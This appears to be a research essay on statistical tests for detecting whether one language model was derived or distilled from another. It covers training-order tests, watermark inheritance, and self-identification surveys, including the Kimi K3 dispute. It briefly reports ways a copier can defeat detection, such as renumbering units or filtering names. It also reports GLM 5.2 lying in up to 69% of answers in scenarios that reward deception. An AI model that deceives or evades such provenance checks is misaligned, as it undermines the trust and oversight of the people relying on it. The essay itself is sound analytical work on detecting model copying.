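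The calculation is the same as for ranking A among control models, but here the random draw makes the alternatives exchangeable. Alternatives also take almost no effort to generate, whereas unrelated model families are scarce.

### The order of the training data

Developers normally shuffle their data before training, which is a random choice of this kind. The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues uses the shuffled order to look for derivation. A language model retains recent training examples slightly better than older ones, so the order of A's training data leaves a faint trace in A and in models built from it.

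1. Take a random sample of A's training texts, and note when A saw each one.
2. Compute the log-likelihood of each text under the suspect B.
3. Subtract the log-likelihood under a reference model that is independent of A's training order. This removes much of the variation between easy and hard texts.
4. Rank the texts by the result and by their position in A's training, and compute Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ between the two rankings. It is 1 if they agree perfectly and averages 0 if they are unrelated.
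5. Convert $\rho$ into a p-value.

If B is independent of the shuffle, every order of the texts was equally likely, whatever B makes of them. With only five texts there are 120 possible orders, so the chance that B's likelihoods rise in exactly the order of A's training is 1 in 120. For $n$ texts, the p-value comes from comparing

$$t=\rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

with a t-distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. (This is a very close approximation for large samples. Comparing the real order with random reorderings gives a strictly exact p-value, but a very small one would take too many reorderings.) The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. A correlation of 0.02 gives a p-value of about 0.02 with 10,000 texts and about $10^{-10}$ with 100,000.

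The shuffle protects an innocent developer who used the same public data. Even if B trained on every document that A did, it can't have learned the order in which A trained on them. The p-value therefore stays valid whatever the two training sets contain, provided that A's developer shuffled the data. If A trained on simple texts first and difficult ones last, for example, B's likelihoods could follow that order even if B doesn't descend from A. Developers who train in several stages can still use the test within any stage whose data they shuffled.

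### What the training-order test found

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 public models with 1 to 12 billion weights, 29 of them based on Pythia and 12 on OLMo. They report p-values of at most about $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases, though their detailed results contain a seventh exception, at $1.7\times10^{-7}$. Four of the exceptions are small Pythia models, and three of those showed no convincing sign of descent, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.6. These three had become much worse at predicting the kind of text Pythia trained on. The paper describes such cases as a trade-off in which a model escapes detection but becomes much worse. But these were ordinary public fine-tunes, and one of them appears to specialise in finance. Such a model could predict general web text poorly and still serve its users well.

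False positives were consistent with the theory. Each of the 29 Pythia fine-tunes descends from a model trained on one of two versions of the corpus, so the null hypothesis is true when the fine-tune is tested against the order of the other version. The lowest of these 29 p-values was 0.014, and the lowest of 29 independent p-values would be at least that small about a third of the time. The test also separates the Pythia twins, even though they agree with each other more often than one of them does with a true fine-tune. Against the training order of pythia-1.4b, the p-value is 0.96 for its twin and $7\times10^{-9}$ for that fine-tune.

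Rejecting the null hypothesis links a model to a training order, which several models may share. Pythia models of different sizes were trained in the same order, so a fine-tune of the 12-billion-parameter model could also test positive against the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Similarly, if A and B are both fine-tunes of P, both carry traces of P's pretraining order. To show that B came from A and not directly from P, A's developer would have to use the order of A's own fine-tuning data, which is a much smaller sample.

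The p-value is valid with any reference model that is independent of A's training order, but the choice of reference greatly affects how much the test can detect. In one comparison on 20 million tokens, testing pythia-6.9b-deduped against its own training order gave a p-value of $8\times10^{-20}$ with its twin as the reference, 0.008 with Llama 3 8B, and 0.21 with no reference. Most developers don't have a twin of their model, so they should expect to get weaker results or need more text.

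The test also needs A's training data and its order, which most companies keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. If the suspect doesn't provide token probabilities, an investigator can estimate them by asking it for the next word. Testing OLMo-7B against its own training order still gave a p-value of 0.00016 with one sampled word for each of 3 million text openings. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1 mini in May 2025, enough queries for a p-value below 0.001 would typically cost about $180. A chat service that replies to a text instead of continuing it would probably be harder to test.

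### When there is only text

Sometimes an investigator has only text, such as the posts of a suspected bot, and can't query the model that wrote it. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two ways of detecting A's training order in such text. One counts how many phrases of up to eight tokens the text shares with each batch of A's training data, then checks whether later batches share more. This requires no training, but it needs a huge searchable index and a great deal of text. When the text came from the unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. A bot's posts don't contain enough text for this method, but a platform might use it to estimate how much of all its text comes from one model.

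The other method needs far less text but more computing. The investigator repeats the last part of A's training several times from a late checkpoint, shuffling the same data differently each time. If A generated the text, it should be more probable under A than under the retrained copies. In experiments with very small models trained on children's stories, repeating the last 2% of training was enough to reach p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens.

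These p-values aren't exact, because they assume that the copies' scores follow a normal distribution. The assumption matters most in the largest experiment, which used existing versions of OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights and had only two copies for comparison. The median p-value there was 0.0014 for 640 tokens. Using a t-distribution instead raises it to about 0.12, and a test that uses only the scores' ranks can't give a p-value below 1/3 with two copies. A developer who wanted an exact p-value of 0.01 would have to repeat the end of the training run 99 times.

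### Random starting weights

When models A and B can both be downloaded, Zhu et al. can test the null hypothesis that they began from separate random weights. Each layer of a network contains thousands of interchangeable units, and their numbering is arbitrary because their starting weights are random. The test pairs each unit in A with the most similar one in B. If unit 1 mostly pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on, the models share an origin, and randomly renumbering the units shows how often this would happen by chance. Among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the same architecture, the test identified all 69 related pairs, and it did not flag two OLMo models trained on the same data from different starting weights. The test can't distinguish a parent and child from two siblings. Someone who copies a model can defeat the exact version of the test by renumbering the units,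 and a version that withstands this has no guaranteed error rate. Zhu et al. count a student that learned only from A's outputs as independent of A, so the test does not apply to most accusations of distillation.

### Watermarks in a teacher's answers

For distillation, the random choice has to be in the answers themselves. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's text using a secret key. In one common design, the key and the last few tokens determine a "green list" of, say, a quarter of the vocabulary, and the model slightly favours tokens on that list. The list changes at every step, so readers don't notice the pattern. In text without the watermark, each token is green with probability 0.25, so the number of green tokens follows a binomial distribution. The probability that 2,700 or more of 10,000 tokens are green is then about two in a million.

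A student trained on watermarked text picks up a weak preference for the tokens the watermark favors in the same contexts. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 instructions with answers, then fine-tuned the older Llama-1-7B on mixtures of watermarked and ordinary examples. The table shows how much of the training data had to be watermarked to give a p-value below $10^{-5}$.

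| What the student provides | Teacher's owner knows which answers the student trained on | Owner doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1% | 5% |
| Text only | 1% | 10% |

Access records can therefore make this test more powerful. If a provider has traced a campaign to particular accounts, it can look for the watermark in exactly the contexts those accounts received. When 5% of the student's data carried the watermark and token probabilities were available, the typical p-value was about $10^{-16}$ if one in 20 of the answers on file had been used for training, and about $10^{-6}$ if one in 1,000 had.

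The binomial calculation is valid only if the watermark it detects doesn't come from the investigator's prompts. Sander and colleagues prompted students with watermarked text to recreate the contexts in which a trace might appear. But even a student that had never trained on watermarked text repeated phrases from the prompts, and its average p-value was below $10^{-30}$. They corrected this by counting each combination of context and next token only once and ignoring contexts that had already appeared in the prompt. The average then rose to between 0.42 and 0.46, close to the 0.5 that theory predicts. An investigator could also score the same outputs under 9,999 unused random keys and rank the real key among them. That would give a valid p-value without the binomial formula, but it wouldn't have prevented this false alarm, because the prompts contained only the real key's pattern.

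*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reported that a newer watermark from Meta also passes from teacher to student. Commercial models are starting to use watermarks too, because European law now requires providers to mark AI-generated text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), text from future Claude models will carry a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Claude will still choose among plausible words at random, but a secret key and the preceding words will replace the usual random number generator.

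Anthropic doesn't discuss whether a student would inherit this watermark. The trace would probably be weaker than in the experiments with Llama. The pattern is sparser in code and factual text, where few words are interchangeable, and programming is one of the abilities a rival would most want to copy. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) also found that students need many more examples to learn watermarks that barely distort the teacher's choices.

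In that work, students learned to write watermarked text themselves, which makes a positive result harder to interpret. If C learned the watermark from A, and B then trained on C's answers, B could carry A's watermark without its developer having used A. Public datasets and web pages can carry it too. Anthropic states that the watermark doesn't identify users, so finding it in B wouldn't show who collected the text. But it would rule out a shared base, shared human-written data and correct answers as explanations, provided the shared base hadn't itself trained on watermarked text.

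### Marks in a teacher's scores

A teacher can also train a student without writing anything for it, by scoring several of the student's answers. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put a mark in these scores in *Radioactive Feedback*. They chose four pairs of alternatives, such as solving a geometry problem with or without coordinates, and registered one alternative from each pair. On a scale of 0 to 100, the teacher added five points to a good answer that used the registered alternative and subtracted five from a good answer that used the other. Students learned these preferences and showed them on new problems.

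The test flagged all eight marked students and none of 40 models from other families. But its p-values come from ranking each student among 100 reference models of the same family, so they depend on exchangeability, like any comparison with controls. All eight students ranked above every reference model, which gave them the lowest possible p-value, 1/101. The paper describes how a secret key could generate the four preferences, but the experiments used preferences the researchers chose. Even if the preferences had been drawn at random, four two-way choices allow only 16 combinations, so the lowest exact p-value would be 1/16. A provider would need at least seven pairs to get an exact p-value below 0.01.

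### Which null each test rejects

Testing for independence from A's training run doesn't establish whether a model was distilled from A. The test can reject independence for a fine-tune of A even if nobody ever collected A's answers. It can also fail to reject independence for a student with its own base that learned from a million of A's answers, because the student may carry no detectable trace of A's training order. A missing watermark is weak evidence against distillation unless the investigator knows that A's answers carried one at the time and that the test would have detected it. Later training can also weaken any of these signals.

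The table includes the main tests based on control models for comparison.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Source of the randomness | Explanations that remain after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement compared with controls (Nikolić and colleagues) | B agrees with A no more often than with a given control | Choice of prompts | Derivation, or a shared base or data that the controls lack |
| Rank among control models | A is exchangeable with the controls | Assumed | Derivation, distillation, or a difference between A and the controls |
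| Teacher's rank on each prompt (Rawat and colleagues) | Each candidate is equally likely to rank first | Assumed | Distillation, a poor reference checkpoint, or a true teacher missing from the list |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | B is independent of the order of A's training data | A's recorded shuffle | Derivation from A, from A's base, or from another model trained in the same order |
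| Pairing of units (Zhu et al.) | A and B began from separate random weights | Starting weights | Derivation in either direction, or a common ancestor |
| Watermark in answers (Sander and colleagues) | B is independent of A's secret key | A's recorded key | Private collection of A's answers, a public dataset, web text, or another student of A |
| Mark in scores (*Radioactive Feedback*) | B is exchangeable with models trained without the marked scores | Assumed | Training on A's scores, or another difference from the reference models |

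## What do the public distillation claims of 2025 and 2026 show when read against controls?

Apart from access records, the public evidence that one company distilled another's model consists mostly of similarity scores and models that give a rival's name when asked who they are. The best-known claims have no watermark or recorded shuffle to support them, so their strength depends on the controls.

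### A ranking by "distillation degree"

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, ranked well-known models by how far they seemed to be distilled. They gave the models three sets of prompts and had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how closely each model's answers matched GPT-4o's in style, logic and content. Average scores ran from 3.63 for Llama 3.1-70B to 4.17 for Alibaba's Qwen-Max, and an earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24. Lee and colleagues concluded that most well-known models show a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions.

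They had no pair of models known to be independent. Every score in the ranking compares GPT-4o with a current model whose training data is largely secret, so it isn't clear what an innocent model would score. But they did test some known students. The table compares these with other models on mathematical prompts. (For the other two prompt sets, the paper prints the same scores twice, so at least one of those tables must be wrong.)

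| Model | Compared with | Known relation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | GPT-4o | trained partly on GPT output | 4.40 |
| GPT-4o, earlier version | GPT-4o | same line | 4.31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | none | 4.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on the test data | GPT-4o | student | 4.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | disputed | 4.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | none | 4.11 |
| Llama-70B distilled from R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | student | 3.78 |
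| Llama 3.1-70B | GPT-4o | none | 3.73 |
| Llama-8B distilled from R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | student | 3.24 |

R1's six students score between 3.24 and 3.78 against their teacher. Every model that Lee and colleagues compared with GPT-4o on these prompts scored higher, except Llama 3.1-70B. The reference answers differ, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, a measure of distillation shouldn't place known students below models with no known connection to the reference model.

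The score doesn't identify the teacher either. R1's largest student scored 3.78 against R1 and 3.76 against OpenAI's o1-preview. R1 itself scored 4.68 against o1-preview, higher than OpenAI's own o1 at 4.50. That is very weak evidence that DeepSeek copied o1, given how the measure scores known students.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model in the table to check that the score responds to distillation. They trained it on the test data, apparently with GPT-4o's answers, and its mathematics score rose from 4.01 after one pass to 4.31 after three. However, they tested it on prompts it had just trained on. They also didn't report its score before training or the score of a copy trained on another model's answers, so the rise can't be compared with the effect of other training. After three passes, the model was only level with Gemini, which they count among the least distilled models.

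Lee and colleagues also tried other models as the reference. Claude, Doubao and Llama still scored low, and the Qwen models and DeepSeek-V3 still scored high. This seems more like a reason for doubt than the confirmation they take it to be. A model that resembles every reference may just give conventional answers, which would raise its score against GPT-4o even if it had no special link to GPT-4o.

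Their second measure counts how often a model contradicts its official identity. A program repeatedly rewrites role-play prompts to find ones that make the model do this. The "strict" version of the score counts only claims to be a GPT or Claude model or to come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so a model distilled from Gemini that claimed to be Gemini would score zero. DeepSeek-V3 scored 25%, but only 7% when Lee and colleagues excluded prompts containing identity-related words, so much of the 25% may reflect suggestion by the prompts.

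The base version of Llama 3.1-70B scored 29%, higher than DeepSeek-V3, while the instruction-tuned version scored 8%. For Qwen2.5-72B the figures were 21% and 0%. Lee and colleagues infer that base models are more distilled. But fine-tuning can't change a model's history, so the drop must mostly show how well each developer taught the model its own name. For example, Phi-4 mostly answered that Microsoft had made it, alone or with OpenAI, even though Lee and colleagues describe it as explicitly designed for GPT distillation. They also mention an innocent explanation for the base models' high rates, which is that public web text contains many chatbot answers.

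### Kimi K3 and the name Claude

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a screenshot soon circulated showing output that identified the model as Claude, made by Anthropic. Michael Kratsios of the White House then accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, citing information held by the US government, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

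Moonshot denied that K3 was distilled from Claude. Its head of business, Huang Zhenxin, attributed K3's performance to a new optimiser, a new attention mechanism, and a new way of passing information between layers, all developed in-house (UDN, *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*). *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) describes outside researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation, some of whom also highlighted K3's technical innovations. Those innovations offer another explanation for K3's performance, but they don't show what it was trained on, since a company can invent a better attention mechanism and still train on Claude's answers.

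The claim about the name is easier to test. On 17 July, researchers asked K3 ten times who it was, with no system prompt. It answered Kimi six times and Claude four times, which gives a rough 95% interval of 17% to 69% for the rate of Claude answers. When the same researchers tested the same service again on 20 July, K3 answered Kimi all ten times, and none of 40 answers across four test conditions identified it as Claude. Even if the true rate had been 17% throughout, the chance of getting no Claude answers in 40 would have been less than one in 1,000. The researchers suspect that Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

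A hidden instruction or a filter can remove a name within days without changing anything the model has learned. So the clean result of 20 July doesn't clear K3, and anyone who first tested it that day would have had nothing to report. An investigator needs a dated record of the service or, better, a downloaded copy of the weights. (Moonshot promised to publish K3's weights on 27 July, as The Insider notes.)

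Testing downloaded weights would also rule out another possible cause, that the service passed the question to Claude. In September 2026 Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had routed live customer conversations through Claude and used its responses as training data, according to ThePrint. If a service does this, an answer that appears to come from Kimi may be Claude's. The name would then be evidence about how Moonshot ran its service, and wouldn't show that K3 had learned to call itself Claude.

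Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, ran a parallel study with reference models. He also found that K3 sometimes claims to be Claude, while a Qwen model and a GPT model never did so in 48 answers each. If the answers are independent, 0 out of 48 puts a reference model's true rate below about 6%, so it is unlikely that the questions alone would lead any model to claim to be Claude. But with only two reference models, the lowest possible rank-based p-value is 1/3. Most of K3's Claude claims also came from one wording of the question, so they are closer to one odd result than to many separate pieces of evidence.

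Greenblatt also found a more specific sign. When he supplied the beginning of K3's answer, K3 continued with the dated identifiers that Anthropic gives to versions of Claude in its API. Claude models don't use these identifiers to describe themselves, so K3 is unlikely to have picked them up by imitating Claude's introductions. Logs of calls to Claude would normally list the identifier beside each answer, which would fit distillation from raw logs. But programmers also write these identifiers in code, much of which is public.

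Some of Greenblatt's evidence points towards OpenAI instead. In K3's reasoning, OpenAI appeared three times as often as Anthropic as a creator to avoid naming, and the style of reasoning was closer to that of OpenAI's models. Developers of open models often train them not to claim to be ChatGPT, because that mistake is well known. A model trained on text from both companies could then identify itself only by the name that its developer forgot to suppress.

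### How often models give another model's name

A wrong name is unusual only if other models rarely give one. In one 2026 survey, 102 models each received 56 short messages in English and Chinese, such as "What is your name?" or a greeting. More than a third identified themselves as a different model at least once. In a larger survey, 190 models answered eight questions in eight languages, five times each, for a total of 320 answers per model. About 60% gave another name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers.

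The two surveys don't necessarily disagree. A model that gives a wrong name in 0.3% of its answers has a 62% chance of doing so at least once in 320 answers, but only a 15% chance in 56. A screenshot of one wrong answer is almost worthless as evidence, because thousands of people questioned K3 in its first week, and even a slip that happens once in 1,000 conversations would probably have produced a screenshot.

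A high and consistent rate is much less common. In the smaller survey, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale gave another name in 77% of its answers, and K3's predecessor Kimi K2.5 did so in 39%. In the larger survey, 95% to 100% of the wrong names from three earlier Kimi models were Claude. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name 88% of the time, but it used more than a dozen different names. Scattered names suggest that the developer never taught the model who it was. A single repeated name needs a more specific explanation, but that explanation could be public text rather than distillation.

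These surveys can't provide a false-positive rate, because nobody knows which of the 190 models learned from the model they named. The survey results describe models in general, including any real students among them. Removing the suspected students to get a cleaner baseline would assume that they are students, which is what the test is supposed to determine.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also misidentified itself when asked in Chinese, calling itself ChatGPT in one answer and DeepSeek in another. The reasoning applied to K3 would imply that Anthropic distilled DeepSeek. A simpler explanation is that much of the Chinese text written by chatbots comes from DeepSeek, so training data often contains that name where an assistant identifies itself in Chinese. Language also affected the older Qwen2.5 models, which often gave a wrong name in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese, presumably because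 their developer had trained the right answer mostly in Chinese.

Both surveys excluded services that add a hidden system prompt, because the prompt could supply or suppress a name. The larger survey still found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names more often through Google's cloud service than through Anthropic's own. Investigators therefore need to send the suspect model and the controls the same questions in the same languages, and record which company was running each model.

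### Assigning Claude's identity to seven models

The researchers who questioned K3 on 17 July also tested whether it had picked up more from Claude than the name. They reasoned that telling a model "You are Claude" should bring out Claude's behaviour if the model had learned Claude's character from Claude's answers. They gave this instruction to K3, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and three other open models (Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.3-70B), as well as to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also assigned each model other identities.

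GLM seemed to respond strongly to a system prompt that told it to be Claude. In five scenarios that reward lying, such as one where a manager will hire only candidates who claim to have finished a task, it lied in up to 69% of its answers with no system prompt and in 22% with the Claude prompt. The researchers then tried other system prompts.

| System prompt given to GLM 5.2 | Deceptive answers |
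|---|---|
| None | 63% to 69% |
| The date only | 43% |
| "Helpful assistant", ChatGPT or GLM's own name | 20% to 40% |
| Claude | 22% |

Giving GLM only the date produced more than half of the drop from 69% to 22%, and a plain assistant identity could produce nearly all the rest. Without these controls, the drop would have looked like evidence that GLM contained a version of Claude.

The same thing happened with politically sensitive questions about China. GLM gave uncensored answers to 17% of them by default and 85% under Claude's name. But the share was also between 62% and 81% when the prompt only placed GLM's developer in the West, compared with 27% when it placed the developer in Beijing. Overall, the test did not show that GLM under Claude's name was any closer to the real Claude than to GPT-5.2.

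K3 lied in about 1% of its answers with or without Claude's name. That rate was close to those of both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, so it is consistent with any carefully trained assistant. On seven of eight measures from personality questionnaires, K3 was statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet 4.6, but GLM matched Sonnet almost as well.

Wording separated the models better. The table shows the share of answers in the deception scenarios that contain each marker. The first marker covers openings such as "I want to be direct with you".

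| Marker | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 | K3 as Claude | GLM 5.2 | GLM as Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "... with you" opening | 88% | 0% | 11% | 11% | 12% | 42% |
| "genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% | 48% | 28% | 69% |
| "I appreciate" | 1% | 0% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 61% |
| Em dash | 0% | 92% | 95% | 92% | 54% | 93% |

K3 uses Claude's typical opening about an eighth as often as Sonnet 4.6 does, and its use of dashes matches GPT-5.2's. GLM moves closer to Claude on the first two markers when it is given Claude's name, but it also starts to write "I appreciate" in 61% of its answers, which Sonnet 4.6 almost never does. The researchers think GLM learned a stereotype of how Claude talks. The experiment included only one version of Claude, so it can't rule out that GLM learned from an older version with different habits.

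This is some evidence against the idea that K3 copied Claude's manner, but weaker evidence against distillation. The researchers picked the markers by hand for these scenarios, and Sonnet 4.6 isn't the model the White House named. A student model trained on Claude's programming or mathematics might also learn little about how Claude refuses a request to lie. To test that, somebody would have to fine-tune one copy of a base model on Claude's code and another copy on a different model's code, then count the same markers in both.

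According to The Indian Express, another group compared open models' reasoning with that of proprietary models in August 2026. The group found striking similarities for K3 but not for two other open models that served as controls. It stated that the work "cannot causally establish distillation".

### Names learned from answers that contain no names

A 2026 experiment shows that a developer can't prevent claims about identity just by deleting every mention of Claude from the training data. The experimenters collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several teacher models and dropped every example that mentioned a model or an AI company. They fine-tuned open models on the remaining examples, then asked them 22 questions about identity, eight times each. As a control, they trained the same models on human-written answers to the same everyday questions.

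The base model OLMo-3-32B named GPT in 25.6% of its answers before this training. After training on the human answers, which added no chatbot text, it named GPT in 45.5%. Its pretraining data mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times, and learning to answer questions was apparently enough to bring out what the model already associated with an AI assistant.

The last column below is the rate after training on the teacher's answers divided by the rate after training on human answers. It is a likelihood ratio for a single answer that gives the teacher's name.

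| Student | Teacher | Teacher's name after human answers | After the teacher's answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-32B | GPT-4o | 45.5% | 70.5% | 1.5 |
| OLMo-3-32B | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8% | 52.8% | 19 |
| OLMo-3-32B | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.8% | 54.0% | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, instruction-tuned | Claude | 4.0% | 40.3% | 10 |

For these students, an answer that names Claude is fairly strong evidence of training on Claude's answers rather than on human ones, but an answer that names GPT provides almost no evidence about the teacher. The ratios of 19 are imprecise because 2.8% is only about five answers. Further answers from the same model would each add much less than another factor of 19, since they all depend on the same training.

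The ratio can be close to 1 for other pairs. Training on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5.5 transferred little to OLMo, and NVIDIA's instruction-tuned Nemotron models hardly changed with any teacher. A student can therefore learn from a teacher without naming that teacher. The experimenters ran each combination only once and regard the work as a proof of concept.

Most of the effect seems to come from style. When the experimenters had another model rewrite Claude's answers in crude "caveman" English, two of three students lost nearly all of the effect, though DeepSeek-V3.1 kept 28 points of its 66-percentage-point rise. The likely explanation is that pretraining data contains examples of Claude's prose next to Claude's name, so a model that learns to write that way also learns which name goes with it. Base models with more recent training data generally showed a stronger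 effect, and the old Pythia models showed none. The effect doesn't require a teacher and student with the same starting weights, unlike the transfer of a fondness for owls through number sequences.

It also makes the exact name unreliable. The fine-tuned students usually gave the name of an older and better-known model from the teacher's family. One Qwen model trained on Claude Sonnet 4, for example, introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So the version a suspect names may not be its teacher, and an accusation isn't refuted just because the named version is too old to fit it.

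The experiment makes it plausible that K3 calls itself Claude because it was exposed to Claude's writing, even if Moonshot had removed every mention of Claude. But about 1,000 answers, which a public dataset could easily contain, were enough to make a Qwen model call itself Claude 40% of the time, the same rate as K3's four answers out of ten. We can't tell from the name whether K3 was trained on such a dataset, on the millions of exchanges that Anthropic alleges, or on the output of another student of Claude that writes in the same style.

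A model can also learn to use its teacher's name without adopting the teacher's other behavior. The Qwen model that had learned to call itself Claude still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers about Taiwan, while Claude Sonnet 4 hedged in all five of its answers.

### QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues applied their reference-checkpoint method to three models whose teachers, if any, are unknown. In their main tests, the reference was the student's own starting point, but here they had to use whatever earlier model was available. They call this a preliminary exploration that can't support definite conclusions.

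| Suspect | Reference | Highest-ranked candidates | Main weakness of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1 | differs by all later reasoning training |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview near the top | small, old and not instruction-tuned |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-2 XL | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview | from 2019, with a very different design |

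Alibaba's QwQ-32B is the strongest case. R1 ranked first on both sets of prompts, well ahead of the next candidate. The dates also fit, since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, after Alibaba's November 2024 preview and before the final QwQ-32B in March. The reference model belongs to the same line and already reasons at length, so the subtraction should remove much of what reasoning models have in common.

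However, the test included few plausible alternatives to R1. At least four of the nine candidates (GPT-OSS-120B, o3 and two versions of Claude Opus) came out after QwQ-32B, so they are useful date controls but unlikely teachers. Of the rest, only R1 provides its full reasoning. OpenAI shows only a summary of o1's, and the other candidates don't write long reasoning by default. If Alibaba had trained QwQ-32B further with rewards for correct answers and no outside teacher, its reasoning might still have moved closer to R1's than to a short summary of o1's. GPT-OSS does provide full reasoning, so the fact that R1 beat it is slight evidence of descent, but one such control can't represent all the ways a model might reason.

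QwQ-32B-Preview could be used to test this explanation, because it is older than R1 and so can't have learned from R1's released answers. An investigator could treat the preview as the suspect and use the Qwen2.5 model it was built on as the reference. If R1 again came first by a wide margin, the method would be favouring R1 for any model that learns to reason at length. If it didn't, the result for QwQ-32B would be considerably more convincing.

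The reference for DeepSeek-R1 is much worse. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, but Rawat and colleagues subtracted the score of DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a far smaller base model from about a year earlier. R1 differs from that model by a new pretraining run on newer web text, instruction tuning and reasoning training, any of which could have made o1's answers more predictable to R1. An untuned reference had already caused the method to miss GPT-OSS as the teacher of students built on an instruction-tuned Llama model. The same error could easily have occurred here, because R1 is tuned and DeepSeek-MoE-16B is not.

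One detail makes the result harder to dismiss. The method works mainly from reasoning, so a candidate that hides most of its reasoning should be at a disadvantage, and o1 still ranked near the top. R1 also shows a large gap on the test for o1's unusual characters, but with the same distant reference. Indirect exposure remains possible, because people had been posting o1's answers online for months before R1 came out. (One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which also supported the research with gifts.)

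A better test would use V3 or its base version as the reference, since DeepSeek has published both. That would isolate the effect of the training that turned V3 into R1. But it would miss anything V3 had already learned from OpenAI's models, so an investigator should report results with both the new reference and the old one.

OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS, has no suitable earlier checkpoint, and Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL mainly to illustrate what happens without one. GPT-2 XL can process only 1,024 tokens at a time, half the maximum length of the texts they scored, and it dates from before chatbots wrote step-by-step solutions. Almost any modern reasoning model should predict R1's text far better than GPT-2 XL does.

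The candidates did not include the full reasoning of OpenAI's own o1, which outsiders can't see but which is a more obvious source than a Chinese model. Without it, the method would rank the closest substitute first. R1 is a natural substitute, particularly if it had itself learned from o1, so the ranking could suggest that OpenAI distilled a Chinese model even if it hadn't. Rawat and colleagues also tried the smaller GPT-OSS-20B as the reference for the larger model. But OpenAI released the two together and probably trained them similarly, so subtracting one from the other could remove a teacher's influence along with everything else they share.
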